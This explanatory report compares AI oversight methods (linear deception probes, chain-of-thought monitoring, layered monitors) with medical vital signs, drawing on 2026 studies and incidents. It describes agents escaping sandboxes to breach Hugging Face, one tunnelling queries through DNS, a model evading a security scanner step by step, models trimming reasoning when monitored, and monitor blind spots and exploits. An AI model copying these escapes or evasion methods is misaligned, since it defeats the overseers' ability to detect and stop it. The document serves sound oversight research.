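In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to build a deception probe from simple facts. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then insert the same statement as its reply in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." They ignore the last five tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), so that the part they use ends before the statement becomes true or false. Only the instruction then differs between the two versions. The researchers record the activations h for each remaining token at one layer, often near the middle of the model, and fit the score s = w · h + b so that it is higher under the deceptive instruction.

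A real h contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose h averages (1, 3) in the honest examples and (3, 2) in the deceptive ones. The simplest choice of weights is the difference between the averages:

w = (3, 2) − (1, 3) = (2, −1)

Setting b to −1.5 gives a score of 0 to a point halfway between the averages. If a new reply contains a token with activations (3, 1), that token scores

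s = 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 1.5 = 3.5

The reply's other two tokens, with activations (2, 3) and (1, 2), score −0.5 and −1.5. The reply's score is the average across all its tokens, 0.5. To choose a threshold, the researchers run the probe on many harmless replies. Suppose 1 percent of them score above 0.4. A threshold of 0.4 then has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent on similar text, and the new reply, at 0.5, sets off the alarm.

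Most deception probes use logistic regression instead of subtracting averages. It searches for the w and b that bring 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s) as close as possible to 1 for deceptive examples and 0 for honest ones. Scoring a new reply works the same way.

Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) calls them the cheapest lie detectors available, whereas using a second language model as a monitor can double the cost of running the first. A developer can therefore afford to run a probe on every token, and the probe can raise an alarm even when the model writes nothing incriminating. But a probe works only on the model it was trained on, and outsiders cannot use one if the developer keeps the model's activations private.

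### The first deception probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained the probe only on simple facts, then tested it on much more complex deception, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96.

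At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the probe reportedly caught at least 96 percent of the deceptive replies. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AISI study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe's score for a reply is the average of its token scores, but the code set the alarm threshold using individual token scores pooled from all the harmless replies. Correcting the threshold did not change how the replies ranked, but it lowered the share of deceptive replies caught in a set of role-playing scenarios from 96 to 73.2 percent.

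Even the corrected false-alarm rate applies only to replies to ordinary requests. Honest replies in situations that might lead a model to lie could set off far more false alarms.

### Other kinds of lying

The recipe worked much worse when Natarajan and colleagues tried it on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies from Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model. The average AUROC was 0.689. In one set, where the model was under pressure to contradict facts it had learned, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to give honest replies higher deception scores than lies.

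They then trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in performance. Choosing the best single wording raised the average AUROC only to 0.721, while choosing the best wording for each set raised it to 0.797. The second figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each wording after seeing the results. Probes trained on part of a set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 in nine of the ten sets. The activations evidently contained enough information to tell lies from honest replies within each set, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often missed another. Natarajan and colleagues recommend building a separate probe for each kind of deception an organization is worried about.

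Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, took the opposite approach and trained one probe on as many kinds of falsehood as possible. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and used larger probes that combine activations from six layers. They tested the probes on agents doing an ordinary task, and some of the agents also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not request, followed by either "Yes" or "No" as its answer. The danger signal was the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers.

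On one set of tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The gap was much larger at a low false-alarm rate, which a useful alarm needs. On the largest Qwen model tested, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

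This is the best evidence so far that a probe can monitor an agent as it works. However, the comparison favors the probe because the language-model monitors were not given the agent's reasoning, which was more informative than actions in OpenAI's tests. The agents were also following instructions to misbehave, so the test does not measure how well the probe would detect a model that misbehaved unprompted.

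### Google's probes for harmful requests

Google already uses probes in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble legitimate ones, such as a student or a security team asking how a past break-in worked. Cybersecurity experts labeled many of the example requests.

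The table compares a linear probe that averages over all tokens, the improved probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to classify the same requests.

| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
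| Missed, short attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed, attacks inside very long inputs | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed, attacks built up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed, attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed, attacks disguised as a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in the long inputs, which could run to a million tokens. A short harmful request surrounded by that much harmless computer code hardly changes the average. Using the highest token score instead solves this problem but can cause more false alarms, because a longer text gives the probe more chances to raise one. One probe of this kind flagged 44 percent of harmless long inputs. As a compromise, the selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Training a probe directly on long inputs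 also worked but required 22 times the resources.

Overall, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of error are wide. In this measure, a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so a developer more worried about attacks might rank the two differently. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8 percent to Gemini. The combination had a lower error than either one alone.

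These probes detect harmful requests from users, not deception or other faults in the model. In anesthesia, the equivalent would be an alarm on the gas supply rather than on the patient. This makes the probes easier to validate, because an expert can usually judge a request by reading it, without knowing what the model believes or intends. The Gemini results show that probes can be practical in a public product, but they provide little evidence about whether a probe can detect a lie.

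### Does the same text give the same reading?

An oximeter should give the same reading twice if the patient's condition has not changed. The activations a probe reads can differ slightly even when the text is the same, because computers round numbers. The rounding depends on how many requests a computer processes together and how many digits it keeps, and both can change from moment to moment in a busy data center.

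In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect with 768 probes on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Between runs, 0.076 percent of the probes' classifications changed when they scored the user's prompt, compared with 2.8 percent when they scored the twentieth token of the model's reply.

Most of these changes occurred because the generated text differed between runs. If two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows may then differ too. At the twentieth token, 12.9 percent of the verdicts changed where the recorded tokens of two runs differed, compared with 0.15 percent where they matched. In the most precise number format, varying how many requests the computer processed together changed none of the verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

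Most of the instability in individual verdicts did not show up in overall accuracy. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 percentage points between runs, because about as many verdicts became wrong as became right. A developer investigating a particular alarm is therefore better off saving the exact text and scoring it again than asking the model to repeat the task.

By this standard, a linear probe is highly repeatable, but Khatri's probes performed easy tasks, detecting spam and distinguishing positive from negative film reviews. Deception probes with strict thresholds probably have more cases near the cutoff, and Khatri expects them to be more sensitive to rounding.

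### What is the probe detecting?

A probe can give repeatable readings and still measure the wrong thing. Training can make it respond to any feature that separates deceptive examples from honest ones, and the two often differ in topic, tone or wording as well as honesty. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes might detect the topic of deception rather than deception itself. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of those probes on honest replies involving sarcasm, an assumed persona or translation, and both produced many false alarms.

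Al Zami and colleagues show how a correlate can produce an excellent score. In one test, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier questioning had shown that they knew them. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are claims not to know the answer. A rule that flags every such claim gets an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

Researchers could correct for this more easily if they had examples in which a model was known for certain to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples, because labeling a model as deceptive requires a claim about its beliefs and goals. They discuss a model trained to summarize loan applications, which was rewarded for favoring some nationalities but penalized for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavored applicants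 more critically. The summaries would look the same whether the model was concealing its reasons or had simply acquired a habit, as an opossum plays dead by instinct.

Smith and colleagues raise two more problems. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions, without intending to mislead anyone. And a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, so that it gives a false answer it believes is true.

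Some researchers therefore take on the easier task of detecting statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intention. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this, and most of their training examples contradict something stated earlier in the same transcript, so a reader can check the label. Narrowing the task makes the labels much more reliable, but it leaves out deception that uses true statements.

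### Testing with controls

Control datasets separate lying from the behaviors that usually accompany it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three such datasets to test eight earlier probes. In one, the model has to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so the true answer disobeys the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs below 0.4 on this test, meaning they usually rated the true answer as more deceptive. The exception got every case backwards in another control test. The probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience, because a model trained to be honest is normally disobeying when it lies.

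The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included examples in which the instructions required a false answer. It scored perfectly on all three controls, which is unsurprising because they had designed its training for that purpose. Its performance on a different problem is more persuasive. The researchers instructed the model to play characters such as a flat-earther, and the probe had to separate true statements from false ones made in the same role. Its AUROC was 0.976, compared with 0.438 for the instruction-based probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

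However, passing the controls does not guarantee that a probe works. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe did almost perfectly on all three controls but scored 0.171 on the role-playing test, so it must have been tracking some other correlate.

Al Zami and colleagues applied a stricter control by comparing lies and honest denials that use the same sentence. On Llama and Qwen, their main probes, based on honest and deceptive role-play, did no better than randomly chosen weights could. They then built another probe by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This probe separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. This is some evidence that activations can reveal a lie about knowledge when the words cannot. But when the researchers allowed false alarms on 1 percent of honest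 answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught even half the lies on any model.

### Changing the activations

A more direct test is to change the activations and see what the model does. If d is the direction in which a probe's score rises, researchers replace h with

h′ = h + αd

while the model is running, where α sets the size and sign of the change. If the model then lies more or less often, the direction influences lying and is not just a by-product of it. In a small test of this kind, Al Zami and colleagues found that such a change made a model less likely to disclose a hidden fact.

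*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes training probes on a balanced selection of honest and deceptive replies, but measuring how often the model deceives, with and without the intervention, on an unfiltered set of prompts. A set filtered to be half deceptive could not show the model's normal rate.

Gupta and colleagues caution that the direction in a model's internal activity that best predicts a behavior may not be the one that changes it. An alarm only has to predict, just as low blood pressure can identify patients at risk even if it isn't what harms them. But a correlate can stop predicting when circumstances change, so evidence that a direction helps produce lies is a reason to expect a probe that reads it to keep working.

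### Models trained to lie

Researchers can also create the condition they want to detect by training a model to have a known flaw. Such a model is called a model organism. Cooney and colleagues made 13 of them from two Qwen models. One behaves as though it knows that the user is a woman. When she asks, it denies having any information about her gender, but it uses feminine forms when it translates her account of a trip to the bakery into French, which is evidence that the denial is a lie.

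The probes did badly on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and a coin toss scores 0.5. The probe from the instruction-based recipe scored 0.85 on models prompted to lie but only 0.52 on models trained to lie. A probe applied to the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had AUROCs of 0.75 on the trained liars, so the threshold was partly responsible for the failure. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, at 0.82, but the test favored it because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

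Cooney and colleagues point out that this problem is hard to avoid. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can detect, and it may leave out the most dangerous ones.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their larger probes on seven of the same kinds of model organism and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately fails at mathematics. In one comparison, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor that reads only text would have no way to tell which model was lying. The probe caught 94 percent of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 3 percent.

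A simpler method did about as well across the eight models, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. Both methods require access to more than the model's text, but the simpler one needs no training.

Hollinsworth and colleagues made their own model, which secretly steers business customers toward a fictional cloud company but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2 percent of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model, in its role as an assistant to free users, may not believe it has the goal. If so, the probe was working correctly, but a developer who tested only the free version would have missed the danger.

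Cooney and colleagues conclude that probes cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may help as one source of evidence among several. Hollinsworth and colleagues are more optimistic. They recommend probes for any deployment of a potentially risky model, partly because they take so little compute, but acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

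## The case that no AI signal yet qualifies, and the case for combining several

Probes and written reasoning each catch only some misbehavior. Skeptics doubt that either will soon justify the trust that anesthetists place in exhaled carbon dioxide, because that trust depends on facts about the human body that have no counterpart in AI models. Many developers accept much of this criticism but think several imperfect signals together can protect people even if no single one can.

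### Human bodies and AI models

A manufacturer can calibrate an oximeter on a small group of volunteers and sell it worldwide because hemoglobin absorbs light in much the same way in everyone, but researchers have to rebuild a probe for each new model. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that the methods hospitals use to monitor medical AI don't solve this problem. Those methods suit a program with a single task, such as predicting sepsis, in a known group of patients. Such a program becomes less accurate as the patients change, so staff know what to look for. A general language model isn't trained for one clinical task or population, so its failures are harder to predict. Kellogg and colleagues add that validated measures and ground truth are scarce, and that hospitals will have to work out alarm thresholds as they gain experience.

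This contrast is partly overstated. Human bodies also vary: oximeters read too high in some people with dark skin, and the same low blood pressure seems harmless in one patient and dangerous in another. Copies of a single AI release are identical, so a developer can put the same model through the same emergency thousands of times, which no anesthetist could do to a patient. Many different models also learned from overlapping text and went through similar tuning, so Kellogg and colleagues recommend that a weakness in one should prompt checks on related models. The larger problem is that much of the calibration has to start again with every release.

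Lack of oxygen also injures every patient in a known way and within minutes, while AI systems can do harm in many ways and at very different speeds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns that contributed to the break-in of July 2026: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating through forbidden channels, and adopting goals from other agents. The first agent left a note for others on May 12, and another reached the internet two weeks later, but the agents didn't run code on Hugging Face's servers until July 11. An agent that already has the right passwords, however, could do damage in seconds.

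But anesthesia has many dangers too, including bleeding and allergic reactions, and nobody expects a capnograph to detect them all. Some AI hazards are as specific as the ones it does detect. An agent in a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the outside, may have no permission to use the internet. Any internet contact is then abnormal, much as a flat carbon dioxide trace is in a patient on a ventilator, and investigators can often confirm it from network records. An alarm for such contact is closer to a vital sign than a general deception score is.

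No AI signal has an agreed normal range, as oxygen saturation does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive private data from Anthropic when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That threshold concerns what a model can do and is not a live reading, but the disagreement shows how hard it is to apply even a written threshold.

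Anesthetists also disagree about thresholds, but they still find blood pressure useful. They all measure it in the same units, whereas a deception score from one probe has no fixed meaning for another. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish benchmark results, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

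Models, unlike a patient's blood, can also sometimes recognize a test, although this doesn't always make them look safer than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they will be graded. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

The skeptics' contrast is weakest on the remedy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI has adopted that is much like the one for removing a doubtful breathing tube. After a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing a training run loses time and money but injures no one. Pausing an agent that is running something people depend on would be riskier, and stopping an agent doesn't recover the passwords it has already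 copied.

### What evaluators conclude

For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), UK AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities, and reviewed the research literature. The report rates the chain of thought as the most informative signal available today. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum of oversight, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. According to the report, methods that examine a model's internals are not mature enough to replace the other signals if those fail.

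The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. The institute's concern is that they depend on features that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in readable text. The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse, and some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the features that matter. These are mainly expert judgments about the future, although the institute's measurements of December 2026 point in the same direction. The experts also disagreed about whether watching and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm. Someone who thinks it would be enough can doubt both probes and written reasoning without expecting disaster.

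In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version also led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

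METR's agreement offers reassurance like that of a minor operation, which a patient can come through safely even with a broken monitor. That reassurance may not last. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitors, so their review is better evidence of gaps in the company's argument than of how often its monitors miss something.

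Anthropic's search for past incidents gives a more concrete example of a miss. Its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. The scan had left out a set of transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Although the original scan was a search of old records, a live alarm can also miss an incident because it doesn't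 cover the activity in question.

All of this gives more reason to distrust the absence of an alarm than to ignore an alarm. If a monitor flags an agent for breaking into a server, investigators can check whether the agent did. If the monitor flags nothing, they learn little unless they know how often it misses such break-ins.

### Several signals at once

Anesthetists never rely on a single reading for a whole operation. An oximeter can reveal that the gas supply contains too little oxygen even when the carbon dioxide trace looks normal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes a similar case for defense in depth, so that if one safeguard fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. The company combines monitoring with sandboxes, limits on what agents can access, and training meant to make models behave well.

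Monitoring begins with probes and an AI reviewer. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describes an investigating agent that can then read everything the suspect agent has done and run code in isolation to test what happened. One version looks for emergencies, and another looks for behavior that researchers should study. In sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison is especially valuable because it brings in evidence that the agent did not write. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

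Reading a model's steps together can reveal a plan that no single step shows. OpenAI describes a model built for long tasks that got around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. The aim of getting around the scanner was explicit in the model's reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards to track the whole sequence of steps.

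### The July replay and the September alert

OpenAI had monitors in July, but it was not running them on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The tests also lacked the safeguards that protect its public products. OpenAI says one of its teams saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand how significant this was. A security alert led investigators to the agents on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

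OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring system running. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to stop them.

The result is plausible because the agents wrote so much about what they were doing. In its chain of thought, one described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". But the replay is much weaker evidence than a live test. To investigate the incident, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behavior it involved. If the expanded system inherited those improvements, the replay tested it on a problem its designers had already studied. Eichhorn's review of the Harvard accidents had a similar weakness, since he also judged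 in hindsight which ones were preventable.

A replay of one incident also can't supply a false-alarm rate or show how the system would handle a different kind of attack. In the replay, nobody on duty had to pick the alert out from others or decide what to do about it. Diario TI points out that the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. The monitors also have to be running to raise an alert, and in July they weren't. OpenAI now requires them for all tests and training runs in which its more capable models use tools.

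An incident on September 20 is better evidence, because the monitors detected it as it happened. According to Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*, an agent in a training run needed biographical facts that its search tools couldn't find. The sandbox blocked ordinary web traffic but not DNS, the system that translates website names into internet addresses. The agent hid questions inside the names it looked up and got replies from a public chatbot. It sent at least 20 queries, some of them to test the connection, such as one asking for the capital of France.

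The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began examining the alert three minutes later. But an automatic mechanism that should have stopped the run failed, so the run continued until a staff member stopped it by hand, about two and a half hours after the first detection. The agent was only putting questions to a chatbot, but a patient without oxygen would have died long before then. We also can't tell from one successful alert how many other escapes the monitors missed.

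### When layers fail together

Suppose three monitors each miss 20 percent of dangerous cases, and an alarm from any one of them is enough. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same case only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the time. Now suppose that a share c of the dangerous cases is invisible to all of them, for example because the system never recorded what the agent did. Each monitor still misses 20 percent overall, so it must miss a share q of the remaining cases, where

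c + (1 − c) × q = 0.2

The share that all n monitors miss is

c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

If c is 5 percent, q is about 0.158, and three monitors together miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³, or 5.4 percent. That is nearly seven times the share they would miss if their misses were unrelated.

| Dangerous cases invisible to every monitor | Missed by all three monitors | Missed after adding a fourth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.16% |
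| 1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 5.1% |

If three monitors share a blind spot of 5 percent, adding a fourth barely reduces misses. Shrinking the shared blind spot to 1 percent cuts misses by more than two-thirds with the original three.

OpenAI's monitors also work partly in sequence, unlike the safeguards in the table. For much of the activity, the reviewer receives only what the probes flag, plus a random 5 percent of the rest. If three stages in a row each catch 80 percent of the dangerous cases that reach them, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 percent lead to an alarm. The random sample raises this to about 52 percent. This sequence saves computing power and weeds out false alarms, but it misses more dangerous cases than the first stage would alone. That is a good reason to make the probes oversensitive, as OpenAI does, and to let the most sensitive activity bypass them. Only safeguards that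 work side by side, such as a sandbox and a separate network alarm, can give the kind of protection shown in the table.

Shared blind spots do occur. In July, a single choice about how to run the tests left the agents without several safeguards at once. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, then examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on July 21. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. A better reviewer would not catch actions that never reach it. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

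Medical readings can fail together too. In a patient with very poor circulation, the oximeter may lose its signal while the exhaled carbon dioxide falls. But those failures tend to produce a warning or an abnormal number, so the anesthetist knows to investigate. An AI monitor that never receives an agent's actions may raise no alarm. Developers could reduce this danger by having missing records trigger an alarm. This is easier than doing the same for missing reasoning, because a tool call should leave a record whether or not the model wrote about it.

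The case for combining signals is good, but it depends on how different the signals are. Written reasoning, network logs and probes draw on different evidence, so together they should catch more dangerous cases than any one of them would. Their separate miss rates aren't enough to calculate how many more. Developers would have to test all three on the same dangerous cases and count those that all three missed.

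### A narrower success in radiology

That kind of counting is easier in radiology, where someone can check the AI's answer against the correct diagnosis. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Five smaller models with different designs examine each scan, and the monitor shows what share of them agree with the main one. When agreement is low, the radiologist should look more closely or get a second opinion. The monitor doesn't need access to the main model's internals, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product.

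The researchers evaluated it on nearly 3,000 scans. When the main model reported a bleed, the warnings improved accuracy regardless of how common bleeds were. When it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the gains because the model was usually right. Monitoring AI agents mostly resembles the second situation, since the great majority of agents' actions are presumably harmless.

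The monitor tended to be wrong about scans that radiologists also find difficult, such as those with very faint bleeds or features that resemble bleeds. The models' mistakes were evidently not independent, even though their designs differed. Performance improved as the researchers increased the number of smaller models from one to four or five. Performance also differed by patients' gender, age and race, a problem the oximeter shares.

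These results cover diagnostic accuracy but not patient outcomes. Even so, this monitor has a firmer basis than a general deception probe, because it predicts one kind of error and researchers can check whether that error occurred. Fang and colleagues caution that each new use requires its own labeled scans.

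## Whether a reading keeps its meaning as models and training change

Anyone who validates an alarm tests it on past cases and assumes that future ones will be similar. This is a safe assumption for pulse oximeters, because hemoglobin absorbs light just as it did in 1985, and forty years of monitoring have not changed that.

AI developers can't assume that a reading keeps its meaning from one model to the next. They replace their models often, and a new model may write down less of its reasoning or carry the same information in different activations. It may also have learned about monitoring from its training text, and may act differently when there are signs of a monitor. Skeptics conclude that validating a signal on one model gives little evidence that it will work on the next, while supporters answer that developers can track such changes and correct for them. On written reasoning, the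 evidence has moved toward the skeptics since March 2026. For probes, part of the problem is surprisingly easy to fix.

### How well models control their reasoning text

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, introduced a test of chain-of-thought controllability, the share of cases in which a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks combines a question from an established benchmark with an instruction that applies only to the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence.

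The 13 models that OpenAI tested scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent on following instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as keeping it in lowercase. Their reasoning often included statements that they were breaking the instruction, but they kept breaking it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the low scores. OpenAI found the scores reassuring because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase when asked may also be unable to keep a plan out of it.

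Controllability fell further as models reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. One small open model's score dropped more than tenfold during this training. Telling models that a monitor was reading their text raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, which was the one discouraging trend.

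OpenAI acknowledged that the test measures whether a model obeys a user, while the danger is a model that hides something for its own reasons. The company also did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It therefore proposed using the test as an early warning that models are getting better at shaping what they reveal, and promised to publish the result for each new frontier model.

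### GPT-6 Astra

The warning came later that year with GPT-6 Astra. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the scores for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, taken from the model's system card, the safety report OpenAI publishes with a release.

| Model | Controllability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Models control short reasoning more easily, so comparing them within one range of lengths is fairer. The March scores were not limited to that range, so they are not strictly comparable with these. But length can't explain a rise from 1.7 to 60.9 percent within the same range. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so these are not the scores of its latest model.

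When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, the model sometimes wrote much less. According to Financial Express, some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning. Astra's monitorability fell further when researchers instructed it to avoid detection.

Yet Astra looked better than its predecessor on other safety tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it set off about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer flags can mean better behavior or a weaker monitor. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 2 percent of tasks and the monitor catches 80 percent of these cases, correctly flagging 1.6 percent of all tasks. If the figure for a newer model is 0.8 percent, that model may misbehave half as often, or it may misbehave just as often while the monitor catches only 40 percent of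 cases. Researchers therefore need to retest the sensitivity of any monitor that relies partly on the reasoning text before they can interpret a drop in flags.

Other results suggest that the signal has weakened but not disappeared. The system card reports that a monitor that could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions always detected when Astra worked on an unrelated mathematics problem alongside its assigned task. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide long calculations inside ordinary-looking text. In UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks, Astra often recognized in its reasoning what its task allowed and then went beyond it, so the text could still show that it was knowingly exceeding its limits.

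A model can write out the reasoning it needs without stating its purpose, much as the thyroid diagnoses left out the influence of the patient's sex. OpenAI therefore goes too far in inferring that Astra can probably avoid detection only in misbehavior that needs no written reasoning. OpenAI also warns in the system card that further declines of this size would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehavior.

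### Problems solved without visible reasoning

How much a model can work out without writing anything down matters even if it never tries to hide its reasoning. The argument from working memory covers only harms that need more steps than the model can manage internally. UK AISI has been measuring that limit with mathematics problems that models must answer without written working. It rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would take to solve it.

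凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings of December 2, gives the latest figures. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems hard enough to take such a student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take the student more than about 6 minutes.

Some of the jump may not be real. Astra's system card had given a figure of about 30 minutes and included AISI's warning that some of the problems might have been in the model's training data. Mathematics is also only a rough guide to other kinds of planning, and nobody has shown that a model able to solve a 40-minute problem internally could plan a 40-minute break-in the same way. Even so, the jump is large enough to justify reexamining any safety case based on the limits of earlier models.

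AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

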